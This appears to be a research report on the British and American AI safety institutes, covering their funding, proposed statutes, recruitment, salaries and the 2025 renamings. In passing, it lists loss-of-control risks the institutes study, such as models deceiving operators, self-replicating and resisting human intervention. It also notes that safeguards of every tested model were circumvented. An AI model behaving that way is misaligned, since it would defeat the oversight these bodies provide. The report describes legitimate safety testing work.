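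The Senate Appropriations Committee released its own bill on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year had begun. The bill would give NIST $1.1 billion, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* (2026). Neither that summary nor NIST's account of the House bill has a separate figure for the institute. On 22 July, the House passed a continuing resolution for 2027 that would hold the institute at about its 2026 level if enacted (Amendment, *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*). In early November the institute still had $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

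| Fiscal year | Requested | Appropriated for the institute | Other money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | No presidential request, as the institute did not yet exist; four senators sought initial funding | Up to $10 million | $10 million award from the Technology Modernization Fund |
| 2025 | An unstated share of $47.7 million in new AI funding for NIST | No separate sum; probably $10 million under the continuing resolution | $4.3 million GSA transfer to NIST, probably part of the 2024 award |
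| 2026 | No increase | Up to $10 million, within at least $55 million for NIST's AI work | None identified |
| 2027 | $27 million | Not settled by mid-November 2026 | None identified |

The institute's basic appropriation has stayed at about $10 million since its first year, even though inflation has reduced what that sum can buy and AI companies have released many more models for it to test.

### Why authorization matters

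Because no law establishes the institute, the next president could close it, merge it with another office or give it a new purpose without asking Congress. An authorizing statute would establish the institute and its main duties in law, and a president could then abolish it only if Congress repealed or amended the statute.

Authorization also indirectly helps a programme get funding. House rules allow members to object to funding for programmes that no law authorizes, though the House often waives these rules. But appropriators have many more requests than they can meet, and a programme that Congress has debated and approved, with a specified sum, is easier to defend than one that an administration set up on its own.

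A 1988 statute authorizes another NIST programme, the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a national network of centres that advise small manufacturers. The statute did not stop the Trump administration from asking Congress to end the programme's funding for both 2026 and 2027, but closing it required Congress to agree. Congress instead gave it the full $175 million for 2026, and the House committee's bill would do the same for 2027. The partnership's centres and clients across the country may have protected it more than the statute did. The institute has nothing comparable, so authorization alone might protect it less well.

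### From the 2024 bills to the AI Security and Innovation Act

The first attempts to write the institute into law came within months of its founding. In April 2024, Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act. That September, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a House bill with a similar aim, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025, so supporters had to introduce new bills.

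Several proposals covering the institute appeared in 2026. A broad AI bill published by the Office of Rep. Lieu opens with a section on it. In early June, Obernolte and Trahan released a broad draft bill with a similar section (*Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Lori Trahan is a Democrat from Massachusetts, so the draft had support from both parties. But it would also override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

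Obernolte also put forward a narrower bill that covers the institute but does not affect state laws. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would amend a 2020 law on national AI research, and its main section keeps the words "advancement and reliability" from the title of Obernolte's 2024 bill. The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That vote is the latest reported step, and the bill would still have to pass the full House and the Senate. It would rename the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which differs from both its name in June and the name it acquired in the autumn.

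The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2032, or $120 million in all. The annual amount is twice the institute's current appropriation but $7 million less than the administration requested for 2027. Obernolte himself called it "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the institute needed. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want the dispute to endanger the bill. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the institute could hire.

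### Arguments for and against a statute

The best argument for a statute is that testing depends on people and relationships that take years to build. Companies are more likely to share unreleased models with an institute they expect to deal with for a decade, and experienced researchers are more likely to join one. A statute could also protect the institute's independence. In the autumn of 2026 the administration asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office, and critics quoted by ABC News feared that political pressure would alter or suppress its findings. A statute that placed the institute inside NIST and required it to publish its results would make it harder to change the reporting arrangements quietly.

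Some people think an agency benefits from being close to the President, who can raise its standing and request more money for it. The budget records give this view some support. The administration requested no increase for the institute in one year and a $16 million increase the next, with no change in the law. But Congress had not granted that increase by mid-November, and a president can also shrink the institute at will.

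A more practical objection is that the bill might set the wrong funding level. Appropriators may treat an authorized amount as the most they should spend. If Congress passed the bill with $20 million a year and the institute later needed $100 million, its supporters would have to argue against a figure they had voted for. The limit on technical experts could do more damage, because a larger appropriation would not remove it. Duties written in 2026 might also be poorly suited to the models of 2032. Congress could reduce this risk by describing the duties broadly and leaving the choice of tests to NIST.

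Opponents of AI regulation have a different reason for caution, since a permanent testing body could become the basis for compulsory testing. The concern has some foundation, because the Biden administration's 2025 budget proposal described how it expected regulators to use the institute's guidance when considering new rules and enforcement. The committee's unanimous vote suggests that few members were worried about this in June 2026. The fight over state laws may be a bigger obstacle. If House leaders combine Obernolte's narrow bill with his broader draft, members who want a permanent institute but also want states to keep their own AI laws will have to choose.

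## Hiring records and pay

When Ian Hogarth became chair of the British taskforce in June 2023, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar. Rajkumar had three years' experience in the field and had paused his PhD that April to work for Donelan. By June 2026 the institute had about 200 staff, over 100 of them technical. Most public information about the growth in between comes from progress reports and job adverts, which the institute wrote partly to attract applicants.

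### From one researcher to more than a hundred

The Frontier AI Taskforce first measured its growth by its researchers' combined years of experience. Eleven weeks after Hogarth started, they had "over 50 years of collective experience" at the frontier of AI. Seven weeks later, at the end of October 2023, the Taskforce put the total at 150 years. The progress reports did not include headcounts until 2024.

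| Date | Researchers or staff | Combined experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 researcher | 3 years |
| 7 September 2023 | Not given | Over 50 years |
| Autumn 2023 | 14 researchers | Not given |
| 30 October 2023 | Not given | 150 years |
| February 2024 | 23 technical researchers | 168 years |
| May 2024 | Over 30 technical researchers | Not given |
| August 2025 | 100-person technical team | Not given |
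| June 2026 | Over 100 technical staff, about 200 in all | Not given |

Total years of experience are a weak measure of what a team can do. Fifty years could mean ten people with five years each or two professors with 25 years each. The professors might choose better tests, but the ten people could run many more of them. The measure also ignores working hours. Yarin Gal, the first research director, kept his post at Oxford, and the taskforce did not say whether it counted his years in full. In its October report, the taskforce announced that the team had tripled its "capacity", but it showed only that the team's total years of experience had tripled.

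Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, called cumulative experience the institute's core performance indicator and reported a total of 168 years in early 2024. This was only 12% more than in the autumn, but the number of researchers had probably grown by more than half over roughly the same period. Two prominent recruits, David Krueger and Rumman Chowdhury, had left by then, and the departure of one experienced person can offset the experience added by several junior hires. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published in May, gave no figure for experience.

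The count of 14 researchers comes from a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary questions. The answer is undated, but it uses the name Frontier AI Taskforce for the body, which places it in autumn 2023. It gives no figure for how many of the 14 worked part-time.

The institute's staff count of "over 100" does not convert part-time staff to full-time equivalents or separate filled posts from planned ones. In Parallel Parliament's *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the minister Feryal Clark gave a more exact figure for another DSIT team, which builds AI tools for the public sector. It had the equivalent of 43 full-time staff against an agreed 70. The label for the institute's count has also changed from "technical researchers" to "technical staff", which could include engineers who maintain computers and security systems, so some of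 the growth after May 2024 may come from a wider definition.

Even so, the growth was large. In February 2024 Hogarth wanted 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year. The AI Security Institute's *Research Director* (2025), a job advert from August, refers to a technical team of 100, roughly three times the number of researchers in May 2024. The institute's *Director AISI*, an advert from June 2026, still gives the figure as "over 100 technical staff". That could mean 130 or 140 people, but a team that had stopped growing would fit the flat budget planned at the time.

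There is little sign that the abolition of DSIT in July 2026 stopped recruitment. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation would take 12 months, or three generations of frontier models, Computer Weekly reported. The AI Security Institute was still advertising research posts that September and had eight listings on its job board in October, although four of them only invited expressions of interest. Adverts are poor evidence of hiring, because one advert can lead to several appointments or to none.

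### Where the British recruits came from

Many of the institute's early leaders came from the alignment community, meaning the researchers, nonprofits, university groups and laboratory teams mainly concerned with alignment and catastrophic risk from AI. By September 2023 the taskforce had researchers with experience at Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, two California nonprofits, and at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. It did not name them or say how many there were. Others on the team had worked at DeepMind and Microsoft.

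| Recruit | Previous or continuing post | Role at the institute or taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | Head of a machine learning group at Oxford | Research director |
| David Krueger | Led a deep learning and alignment group at Cambridge | Helped plan the first research programme |
| Jade Leung | Led work on the governance of advanced AI at OpenAI | Joined October 2023; later chief technology officer |
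| Rumman Chowdhury | Head of Humane Intelligence; formerly led an AI ethics team at Twitter | Safety infrastructure and effects on society |
| Geoffrey Irving | Led the Scalable Alignment Team at Google DeepMind | Research director, later chief scientist |
| Chris Summerfield | Professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford | Research director for effects on society |

Irving was probably the clearest link to alignment research. He is best known for "debate", a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than their overseers. Two systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges the argument, in the hope that this is easier than answering the question alone. Before DeepMind, he led a language model alignment team at OpenAI.

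Gal is harder to classify, as his field is machine learning in general and he took the job alongside his professorship. Chowdhury and Summerfield brought expertise in AI's effects on individuals and society, though Summerfield had also collaborated with DeepMind since its early days. Chowdhury had organised the largest public event of 2023 for attacking generative AI systems to find their faults. She worked with the taskforce for only a few months, after which Hogarth wrote that she and the taskforce would find "other ways of collaborating".

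Other managers came from the civil service and the intelligence agencies. Ollie Ilott, the taskforce's first director, had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office and, earlier, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. According to the AI Security Institute's *Equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks*, a later interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

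The first advisory board had a similar mix. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, a co-founder of the Alignment Research Center who had led OpenAI's language model alignment team, joined in September 2023. The other five initial members were the director of GCHQ, two national security officials, the chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges and Matt Clifford, an investor who was helping to organise the Bletchley summit.

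Partnerships let the Frontier AI Taskforce use specialists it had not hired. ARC Evals, which had tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release for their ability to copy themselves and gather resources, agreed to help assess risks before the summit. Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the policy research organisation RAND also took part. By the end of October the taskforce had 11 partners. They included Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm; Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy; and Apollo Research, a new partner that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. By February 2024 the network had more than 20 members.

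These names show that the alignment community strongly influenced the institute's early research leadership. They are much weaker evidence about the other hundred or so technical staff. Progress reports name the recruits most likely to impress other researchers, and the job adverts mention "alumni" of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind without giving their share of the staff. By 2026 the chemical and biological team included virologists and bacteriologists, and the team studying AI's influence on people wanted social scientists who could run randomised trials. Few of those specialists are likely to have come through alignment organisations.

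### The American institute and Paul Christiano

The US institute's first leaders had more varied backgrounds. In February 2024 the Commerce Department chose Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had worked on Executive Order 14110, as the institute's first director. Elham Tabassi, a NIST scientist who had led the agency's AI risk management framework, became chief technology officer.

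The department also wanted to hire Christiano. In March 2024, before the department announced his appointment, the tech news site VentureBeat reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign over it. They objected to his connections with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has devoted much of its money to risks from AI. They also objected to longtermism, a related view that gives great moral weight to people in the distant future. According to the report, employees feared these commitments would compromise the institute's objectivity, and one source complained that the department had rushed the appointment through.

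The report relied on anonymous sources, so it is evidence that some people at NIST were angry, but it does not reliably show how many. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo still appointed Christiano head of AI safety in April. She defended the leadership team she chose as the best people in their fields. The other appointees included Adam Russell, a former manager of defence research programmes, and Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford.

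Christiano was well qualified for the job, which involved designing and running tests of frontier models for abilities that could threaten national security. Few people had done such work, and ARC Evals had begun as part of the organisation he co-founded. A NIST scientist could accept this and still object that someone preoccupied with catastrophe might neglect bias, privacy or the reliability of ordinary products. That objection had some merit, but Kelly, not Christiano, ran the institute. Excluding everyone with strong views about catastrophic risk would also have excluded many of the people who knew how to test for it.

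His former job at OpenAI raised a more ordinary concern about conflicts of interest, because the institute would test the company's models. The same concern applied to Leung and Irving in Britain. The British taskforce applied DSIT's usual conflict of interest policy to its recruits, as well as the government's rules on the jobs officials may take after leaving.

NIST did not publish a separate headcount for the institute in 2024. The nearest official figure, the equivalent of 67 full-time staff in fiscal 2025, covers the agency's whole AI programme. If each employee cost $200,000 in pay and benefits, a $10 million appropriation would have covered 50 people, with nothing left for contracts or computing. The US institute therefore probably had a few dozen staff at most, and its technical team may well have been smaller than the team of about 30 researchers in London.

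### Exceptions to open competition

The British civil service normally has to advertise its jobs and choose the best candidate through "fair and open competition". In 2024 the institute asked the Civil Service Commission, the regulator that enforces this rule, for a faster route, because AI researchers were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the arrangement that followed.

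The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act allows the Commission to exempt an appointment from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. DSIT argued that it had to build the team urgently and that the skills did not exist elsewhere in government. The Commission then tried "class approvals", which set conditions for a type of role and for how the institute assesses candidates. The institute could appoint a small number of people under those conditions, but it had to interview them on technical ability and behaviour and report regularly on its use of the exceptions. The Commission later increased DSIT's allowance and offered the same approach to other organisations.

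This is a sensible compromise for a field with few qualified people, but a manager who can skip an open competition may hire acquaintances. That is a real danger when many candidates have worked at the same few organisations. Compulsory interviews and the publication of senior exceptions reduce the risk. The exceptions are also meant to bring in skills for a fixed period, so a researcher hired this way may have less job security than an ordinary civil servant. In its article, the Commission describes its own success but does not say how many people were hired or how long hiring took.

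Ordinary applicants face a longer process, which few could complete in a week. The AI Security Institute's advert *Misuse Red Team*, which closed on 30 September 2026, lists up to six stages: an initial assessment, a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioural interview and a final interview with senior leaders.

Staff can also join on secondment. The founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, joined the taskforce this way in 2023 to develop tests of AI's effects on society. In 2025 the institute was willing to consider a secondment for a research director if it lasted at least 12 months. Some junior contracts are shorter, such as a six-month research post that the AI Security Institute advertised in spring 2026 as suited to recent master's graduates and doctoral students. People on six-month contracts have to start looking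 for their next job almost at once because, unlike secondees, they have no secure job to return to.

### Visas and security vetting

According to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the AI Security Institute can sponsor visas for technical staff of almost any nationality. Policy and operations staff must meet stricter civil service nationality rules, which admit Commonwealth citizens and people with settled status, among others. In May 2024 the institute announced a San Francisco office so that it could recruit on both sides of the Atlantic, but all eight jobs on its job board in October 2026 were in London.

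Vetting narrows the choice again. All staff need a basic check, and some posts require more.

| Clearance | Usual UK residence | Where the institute asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard | None given | All posts |
| Counter-Terrorist Check | At least 2 years | Strong preference for many research posts |
| Security Check | At least 2 years on the careers page; normally 5 in adverts | Director, security engineers, some chemical and biological posts |
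| Developed Vetting | About 10 years | Possible for some chemical and biological posts |

The general guidance and the AI Security Institute's advert *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* (July 2026) give different residence periods for the Security Check. Someone who had lived in London for three years would qualify under the guidance but might not under the advert. Both use words such as "usually" and "normally", so exceptions must be possible. The institute sponsors the clearance, and applicants do not need to have it already.

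An experienced researcher from California could therefore get a visa and a job testing safeguards, but would have trouble joining the work closest to national security. The institute reserves some engineering posts in its chemical and biological team for British citizens. One of these, for a senior engineer, was open in spring 2026, and what seems to be the same post was still on the job board in October. The October listing may be for a second vacancy, but the post may also have been hard to fill, since there must be few British citizens who have lived in the country for five years, can build software at this level and want to work on biosecurity.

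### Current salaries

Technical salaries at the British institute in 2026 ranged from £65,000 to £145,000. Each consisted of a civil service base salary and a "technical allowance", which was ordinary pay.

| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
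| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

The allowance makes up about two-fifths to half of total pay. It lets the institute pay far more than the normal rate for a grade without changing the grades, and puts these jobs outside the civil service's standard pay framework for digital specialists. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to base salary, so at Level 7 it comes to about £21,600, or 15% of total pay.

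Total salaries have not risen recently. An older pay table in Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* lists the same totals at every level, but with lower base salaries and larger allowances. At Level 7, the base has since risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount. That change gives an employee about £1,700 a year more in pension contributions but no more take-home pay, while inflation reduces what the salary can buy.

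The June 2026 advert for a director, who would lead the institute jointly with a chief research officer, offered a salary of £100,000 to £162,500. A director paid the minimum would earn £45,000 less than a Level 7 researcher.

Other public research employers generally pay less than the AI Security Institute. In October 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a permanent post, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, at £96,000 to £115,000. In June it offered £45,505 to £51,465 for a two-year post that required eligibility for Developed Vetting. The AI Security Institute's lowest technical salary is about £13,500 above the top of that range. The jobs are not exactly equivalent, but an academic who moves to the AI Security Institute may well get a pay rise.

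Someone who moves from a leading AI company to the institute will usually take a large pay cut. Anthropic's 2025 adverts for alignment researchers in London offered salaries starting at roughly £250,000, not counting any shares. That is more than 1.7 times the top of the institute's pay scale and nearly four times the bottom. The institute told candidates for research director in 2025 that it would consider paying more than £145,000, but it could hardly have matched a company's salary without paying one researcher more than its own director.

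### Competing on mission

Hogarth acknowledged the gap in October 2023, when he said the hardest part of building the taskforce was persuading leading researchers to join the government. "We can’t compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission", he wrote. He thought researchers also valued the prestige of the leading companies and the chance to learn there.

Irving's appointment is the best piece of evidence for his argument. In July 2023 a potential recruit told Hogarth and Rajkumar that the taskforce might attract some good people but perhaps never "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Seven months later Irving had left Google DeepMind to join it. Leung had already come from OpenAI. The technical team grew from one person to at least 100 in about two years, which is hard to explain by pay because its salaries were well below those at AI companies.

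Besides its mission, the institute offers higher pay than much of the public sector, access to unreleased models and a lot of computing power, and permission to publish. It also promises freedom from "product pressure". These benefits match the prestige and learning that Hogarth listed among the companies' attractions, and they would appeal even to someone with little interest in public service. Separating their appeal from that of the mission would require knowing how many candidates declined offers and why, which the institute does not publish.

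*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite its lower salaries. For this claim it cites the Civil Service Commission's article, which describes the recruitment process but gives no hiring figures.

Appealing to mission also affects who applies. The taskforce sought people who "care deeply about the societal impacts and long-term implications of their work" in one of its first adverts, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. In July 2026 the institute still wanted a security engineer who took "the trajectory of frontier AI seriously". People already worried about advanced AI are the most likely to accept lower pay to work on it, so this kind of recruitment draws on the alignment community. It also makes it harder for ministers to change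 the work, because a researcher who gave up £100,000 a year for a mission has little financial reason to stay if that mission changes.

Hogarth's argument was about recruitment, and the record on retention is more mixed. Krueger stayed about six months. Leung served for almost three years before moving, for personal reasons, to a part-time role as vice-chair at the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In February 2024 Hogarth had invited applicants to work with "Chris, Geoffrey, Jade and Yarin". At least three of those four have since left the posts they held then.

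People who could replace them are even scarcer than good researchers. The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer*, another advert from June 2026, requires a record of original research on frontier AI, experience of running large scientific programmes, and enough standing to deal directly with ministers and the heads of laboratories. Almost anyone who meets these requirements could earn several times as much at the companies whose models the institute tests.

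## Official texts on the 2025 renamings

The British and American governments both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names in the first half of 2025. The British government explained its change in four texts: a speech by the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February; a press release from the same day; and a letter to a House of Commons committee and a written statement to Parliament, both dated 24 February. The American record consists mainly of one Commerce Department statement from 3 June. These texts are good evidence of which risks each government wanted its institute to study, but as statements of intention they don't show how many researchers went on to work on each risk.

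### The four British priorities

The table compares the four texts from February 2025 with the four areas that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology chose for early testing in November 2023. The department expected the list of areas to grow.

| Priority in 2023 | Main subjects in 2023 | Position in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Cybercrime, biology and chemistry, weapons, persuasion, mass disinformation | Kept weapons and cyber-attacks; added fraud and child sexual abuse; no mention of persuasion or disinformation |
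| Societal impacts | Bias and discrimination, psychological harm, privacy, manipulation, effects on democracy | Dropped bias; no specific plans for the rest |
| System safety and security | Ways round a model's safeguards; poorly protected model weights, which a thief could copy | Kept safeguards, in the speech; no mention of weights |
| Loss of control | Deceiving operators, self-replication, resisting human intervention, building more powerful AI | Kept in the speech, letter and statement; missing from the press release |

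Most of the additions concerned crime and defence. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office and, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, would study, among other subjects, how to stop people using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation. These additions had precedents, since cybercrime was already on the 2023 list and DSIT had planned that year to draw on the expertise of the "defence and national security community".

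In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. He said the government would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. In 2023, DSIT had promised to make the institute's work "available to the world". The institute published its 2026 findings on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the restriction on public discussion either lapsed or had exceptions.

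Kyle continued to discuss loss of control, and in stronger terms than his predecessors. In 2023 DSIT attributed the fear of catastrophe to "some experts". In Munich, Kyle himself said that losing control of advanced systems, particularly artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work), "would be catastrophic". In his letter to the Commons committee, Kyle (2025) warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and repeated the warning in the written statement.

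The press release left out the institute's work closest to alignment. *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, a news report by Say, followed the release closely and so described only weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. Its readers could easily have concluded that the institute had given up that work.

The government's later statements suggest otherwise. In October 2025, Lloyd answered a question in the House of Lords about whether the institute would gain binding regulatory powers (Lloyd 2025, *AI Security Institute*). She said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and listed the institute's subjects as cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse, and "risks from autonomous systems". That last category is broader than loss of control, because an AI agent can also do damage through an ordinary mistake. But it need not involve crime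 or hostile states, so its inclusion eight months after the renaming is good evidence that ministers still wanted this research.

### What happened to bias

Work on bias was the clearest cut, although Kyle was inconsistent about whether it was a cut. He told the Commons committee in a letter that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which implies a decision about the future. In *AI Security Institute*, his written statement of the same day, Kyle (2025) said that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work "doesn't centre on" those issues. The founding paper fits the letter better, because it made bias part of one of the four priorities and proposed tools for finding it in training data.

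Freedom of speech is different, because the founding paper gave the institute no work on it. The nearest subjects were disinformation and the "filter bubble" effects of personalised assistants, which may show people only what they already agree with. Disowning a task the institute never had required no change to its work, and it may have reassured people who suspected that AI safety was a euphemism for censorship. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship when he renamed the American institute four months later.

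Kyle also told his Munich audience that the institute's scientists were not "deciding what counts as bias". Researchers can measure bias without deciding that. For example, they could report how often a model rejects identical job applications under different names, and leave politicians to judge what difference is acceptable. Kyle's argument is a reasonable one for keeping scientists out of the political judgement, but it is not a reason for them to stop measuring bias.

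The status of the other societal impacts is unclear. Fortune (2025) reported that Britain had explicitly dropped disinformation along with bias, but none of the four official texts mentions disinformation or contains anything specific about privacy, psychological harm or manipulation. In 2026 the institute was still recruiting social scientists to study AI's influence on people, so the government's silence on a subject in February 2025 is weak evidence that work on it stopped.

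Kyle assured the committee that his department would address bias in other ways. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social remedies for discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which aims for safe adoption of AI across the economy. As he described them, neither programme would test frontier models for discrimination before release, although the institute was well placed to do so.

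The arrangement also depended on DSIT, which the government dissolved in July 2026. The Cabinet Office announced that an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport would handle online safety and disinformation. Its fact sheet on the reorganisation mentions neither the Fairness Innovation Challenge nor AI assurance.

### Two meanings of "security"

The institute's new name is misleading by the definitions in the 2023 paper. DSIT defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attackers who might disrupt, damage or steal them. It defined AI safety much more broadly, as preventing any harm from AI, deliberate or accidental, whether to one person or to the whole world. A model that helped a terrorist make a nerve agent would therefore have been a safety problem rather than a security problem.

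In 2025 Kyle used "security" to mean national security and the prevention of crime. Under this usage, the nerve agent, fraud and child sexual abuse all became security problems. Model theft, a central example of a security problem in 2023, hardly features in the new texts. Loss of control fits awkwardly under either meaning because it needs no attacker. Kyle could include it only by treating anything that might seriously harm the country as a security risk.

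Ian Hogarth, who was still the institute's chair, defended the new name in the press release by saying that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". This is largely fair if he meant national security, but wrong by the 2023 definition, under which security meant protecting AI systems from attack and was only part of one of four priorities. The founding paper did put both "AI safety and security" within the institute's scope, but this does not support Hogarth's claim, because DSIT was using the narrower meaning.

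The same line is evidence against the explanation in OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), a database entry that says the new name reflects a "broader mandate" covering both safety and security. The institute's mandate covered both from its first day. Its current mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", a phrase that avoids the problem of definition and could cover everything on the 2023 list, including bias.

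### From "trustworthy" to "secure" in the United States

The American institute began with broader language. According to Biometric Update, its purpose in 2023 was to develop tests, evaluations and guidelines for "trustworthy" AI. It originated from Executive Order 14110, whose full title referred to the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development and use of AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under it, which made the institute an obvious candidate for review. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* reproduces his instruction.

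The first reported change affected its outside partners. In early March, according to Biometric Update, NIST sent members of the institute's research consortium an updated agreement that instructed scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. By April, the President's directive against "ideological bias" had also begun to reach government scientists, according to *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025). These second-hand accounts suggest that NIST was avoiding both safety and fairness, whereas Kyle had dropped fairness and kept most of safety. However, an agreement with partners does not show what the institute's own staff had to stop doing.

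The word "safety" nearly stayed in the institute's name. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) cited a draft press release that gave the renamed body largely the same responsibilities, including its international work. On 27 May, Lutnick told an awards ceremony that people wanted a place to ask "Is this a safe model?", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A week later he announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in a statement that used "safety" only in the institute's old name.

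In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had operated "under the guise of national security". He said innovators would no longer face such limits, but their systems would remain secure to national security standards. Carvao (2025) found this language somewhat contradictory. It makes sense if Lutnick meant that the standards would be voluntary, but the institute's testing was already voluntary under President Biden. The institute had no power to regulate or censor anyone, so it is largely unclear from his complaint what he wanted it to stop doing.

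The statement gives CAISI six tasks. CAISI would keep the institute's voluntary agreements and national security testing, but it would also compare American systems with those of adversaries and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation, which made its role much more openly competitive.

According to the list, evaluators were to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" could exclude a good deal of research, since a manager could use it to reject work on loss of control as speculative, although "such as" leaves room for a researcher who can show a model deceiving its operators. The tasks include "covert, malicious behavior", but only as something to look for in adversaries' systems.

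American officials also use "security" in both senses. CAISI's first task was to improve the security of AI systems, which is close to DSIT's 2023 definition, and its second concerned national security. The June 2026 order on AI also covers both. The President wants to harden information systems against external threats (Federal Register, 2026), while the voluntary testing that Newsday (2026) described concerns the models' national security risks.

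The AI Action Plan of July 2025 dealt with bias more directly. According to Brookings, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that develop or use AI. It also told federal agencies to buy large language models only from developers whose systems were "free from top-down ideological bias". Bias remained a concern of American policy, but its meaning had changed. Enforcing the purchasing rule would require someone to decide what counts as ideological bias, the kind of judgement Kyle wanted to keep away from scientists.

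### How people interpreted the changes

The strongest objection to the British renaming came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works to make data and AI benefit society. Its associate director, Michael Birtwhistle, told Say that the government risked leaving "a whole range of harms" to people and society unaddressed, after promising to tackle them through the institute. His best evidence was the International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Kyle had cited it on the danger from AI models themselves, but it also found that biased systems were already causing harm. Birtwhistle was right that the government had narrowed the institute's remit. None of these texts records what the institute had achieved on bias by then, so they don't show whether the public lost any protection.

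Khlaaf (2025), the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, welcomed signs that the renamed institute might investigate the dangers of military AI, and did not mention the loss of bias work. She feared that superficial testing "under the banner of security" would lead to systems being approved before they were ready, and wanted evaluators who were insulated from industry partnerships. The press release gave her some grounds for concern, because it announced the renaming together with a new partnership between the government and Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. A separate team, the Sovereign AI unit, was responsible for the partnership, so it is evidence of a close relationship between the government and the company, but not of pressure on the testers.

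Hogarth's claim of continuity has more support than these critics allowed. Three of the four founding priorities dealt mainly with misuse, safeguards and loss of control, and the director of GCHQ sat on the first advisory board. Kyle's evidence of growing danger also came from research done under the old name, which found that models could answer chemistry and biology questions at PhD level and that attackers could get round the safeguards of every model the institute tested. But Kyle's promise that the institute's work "won't change" could not be literally true, because the institute was gaining a team and losing a subject.

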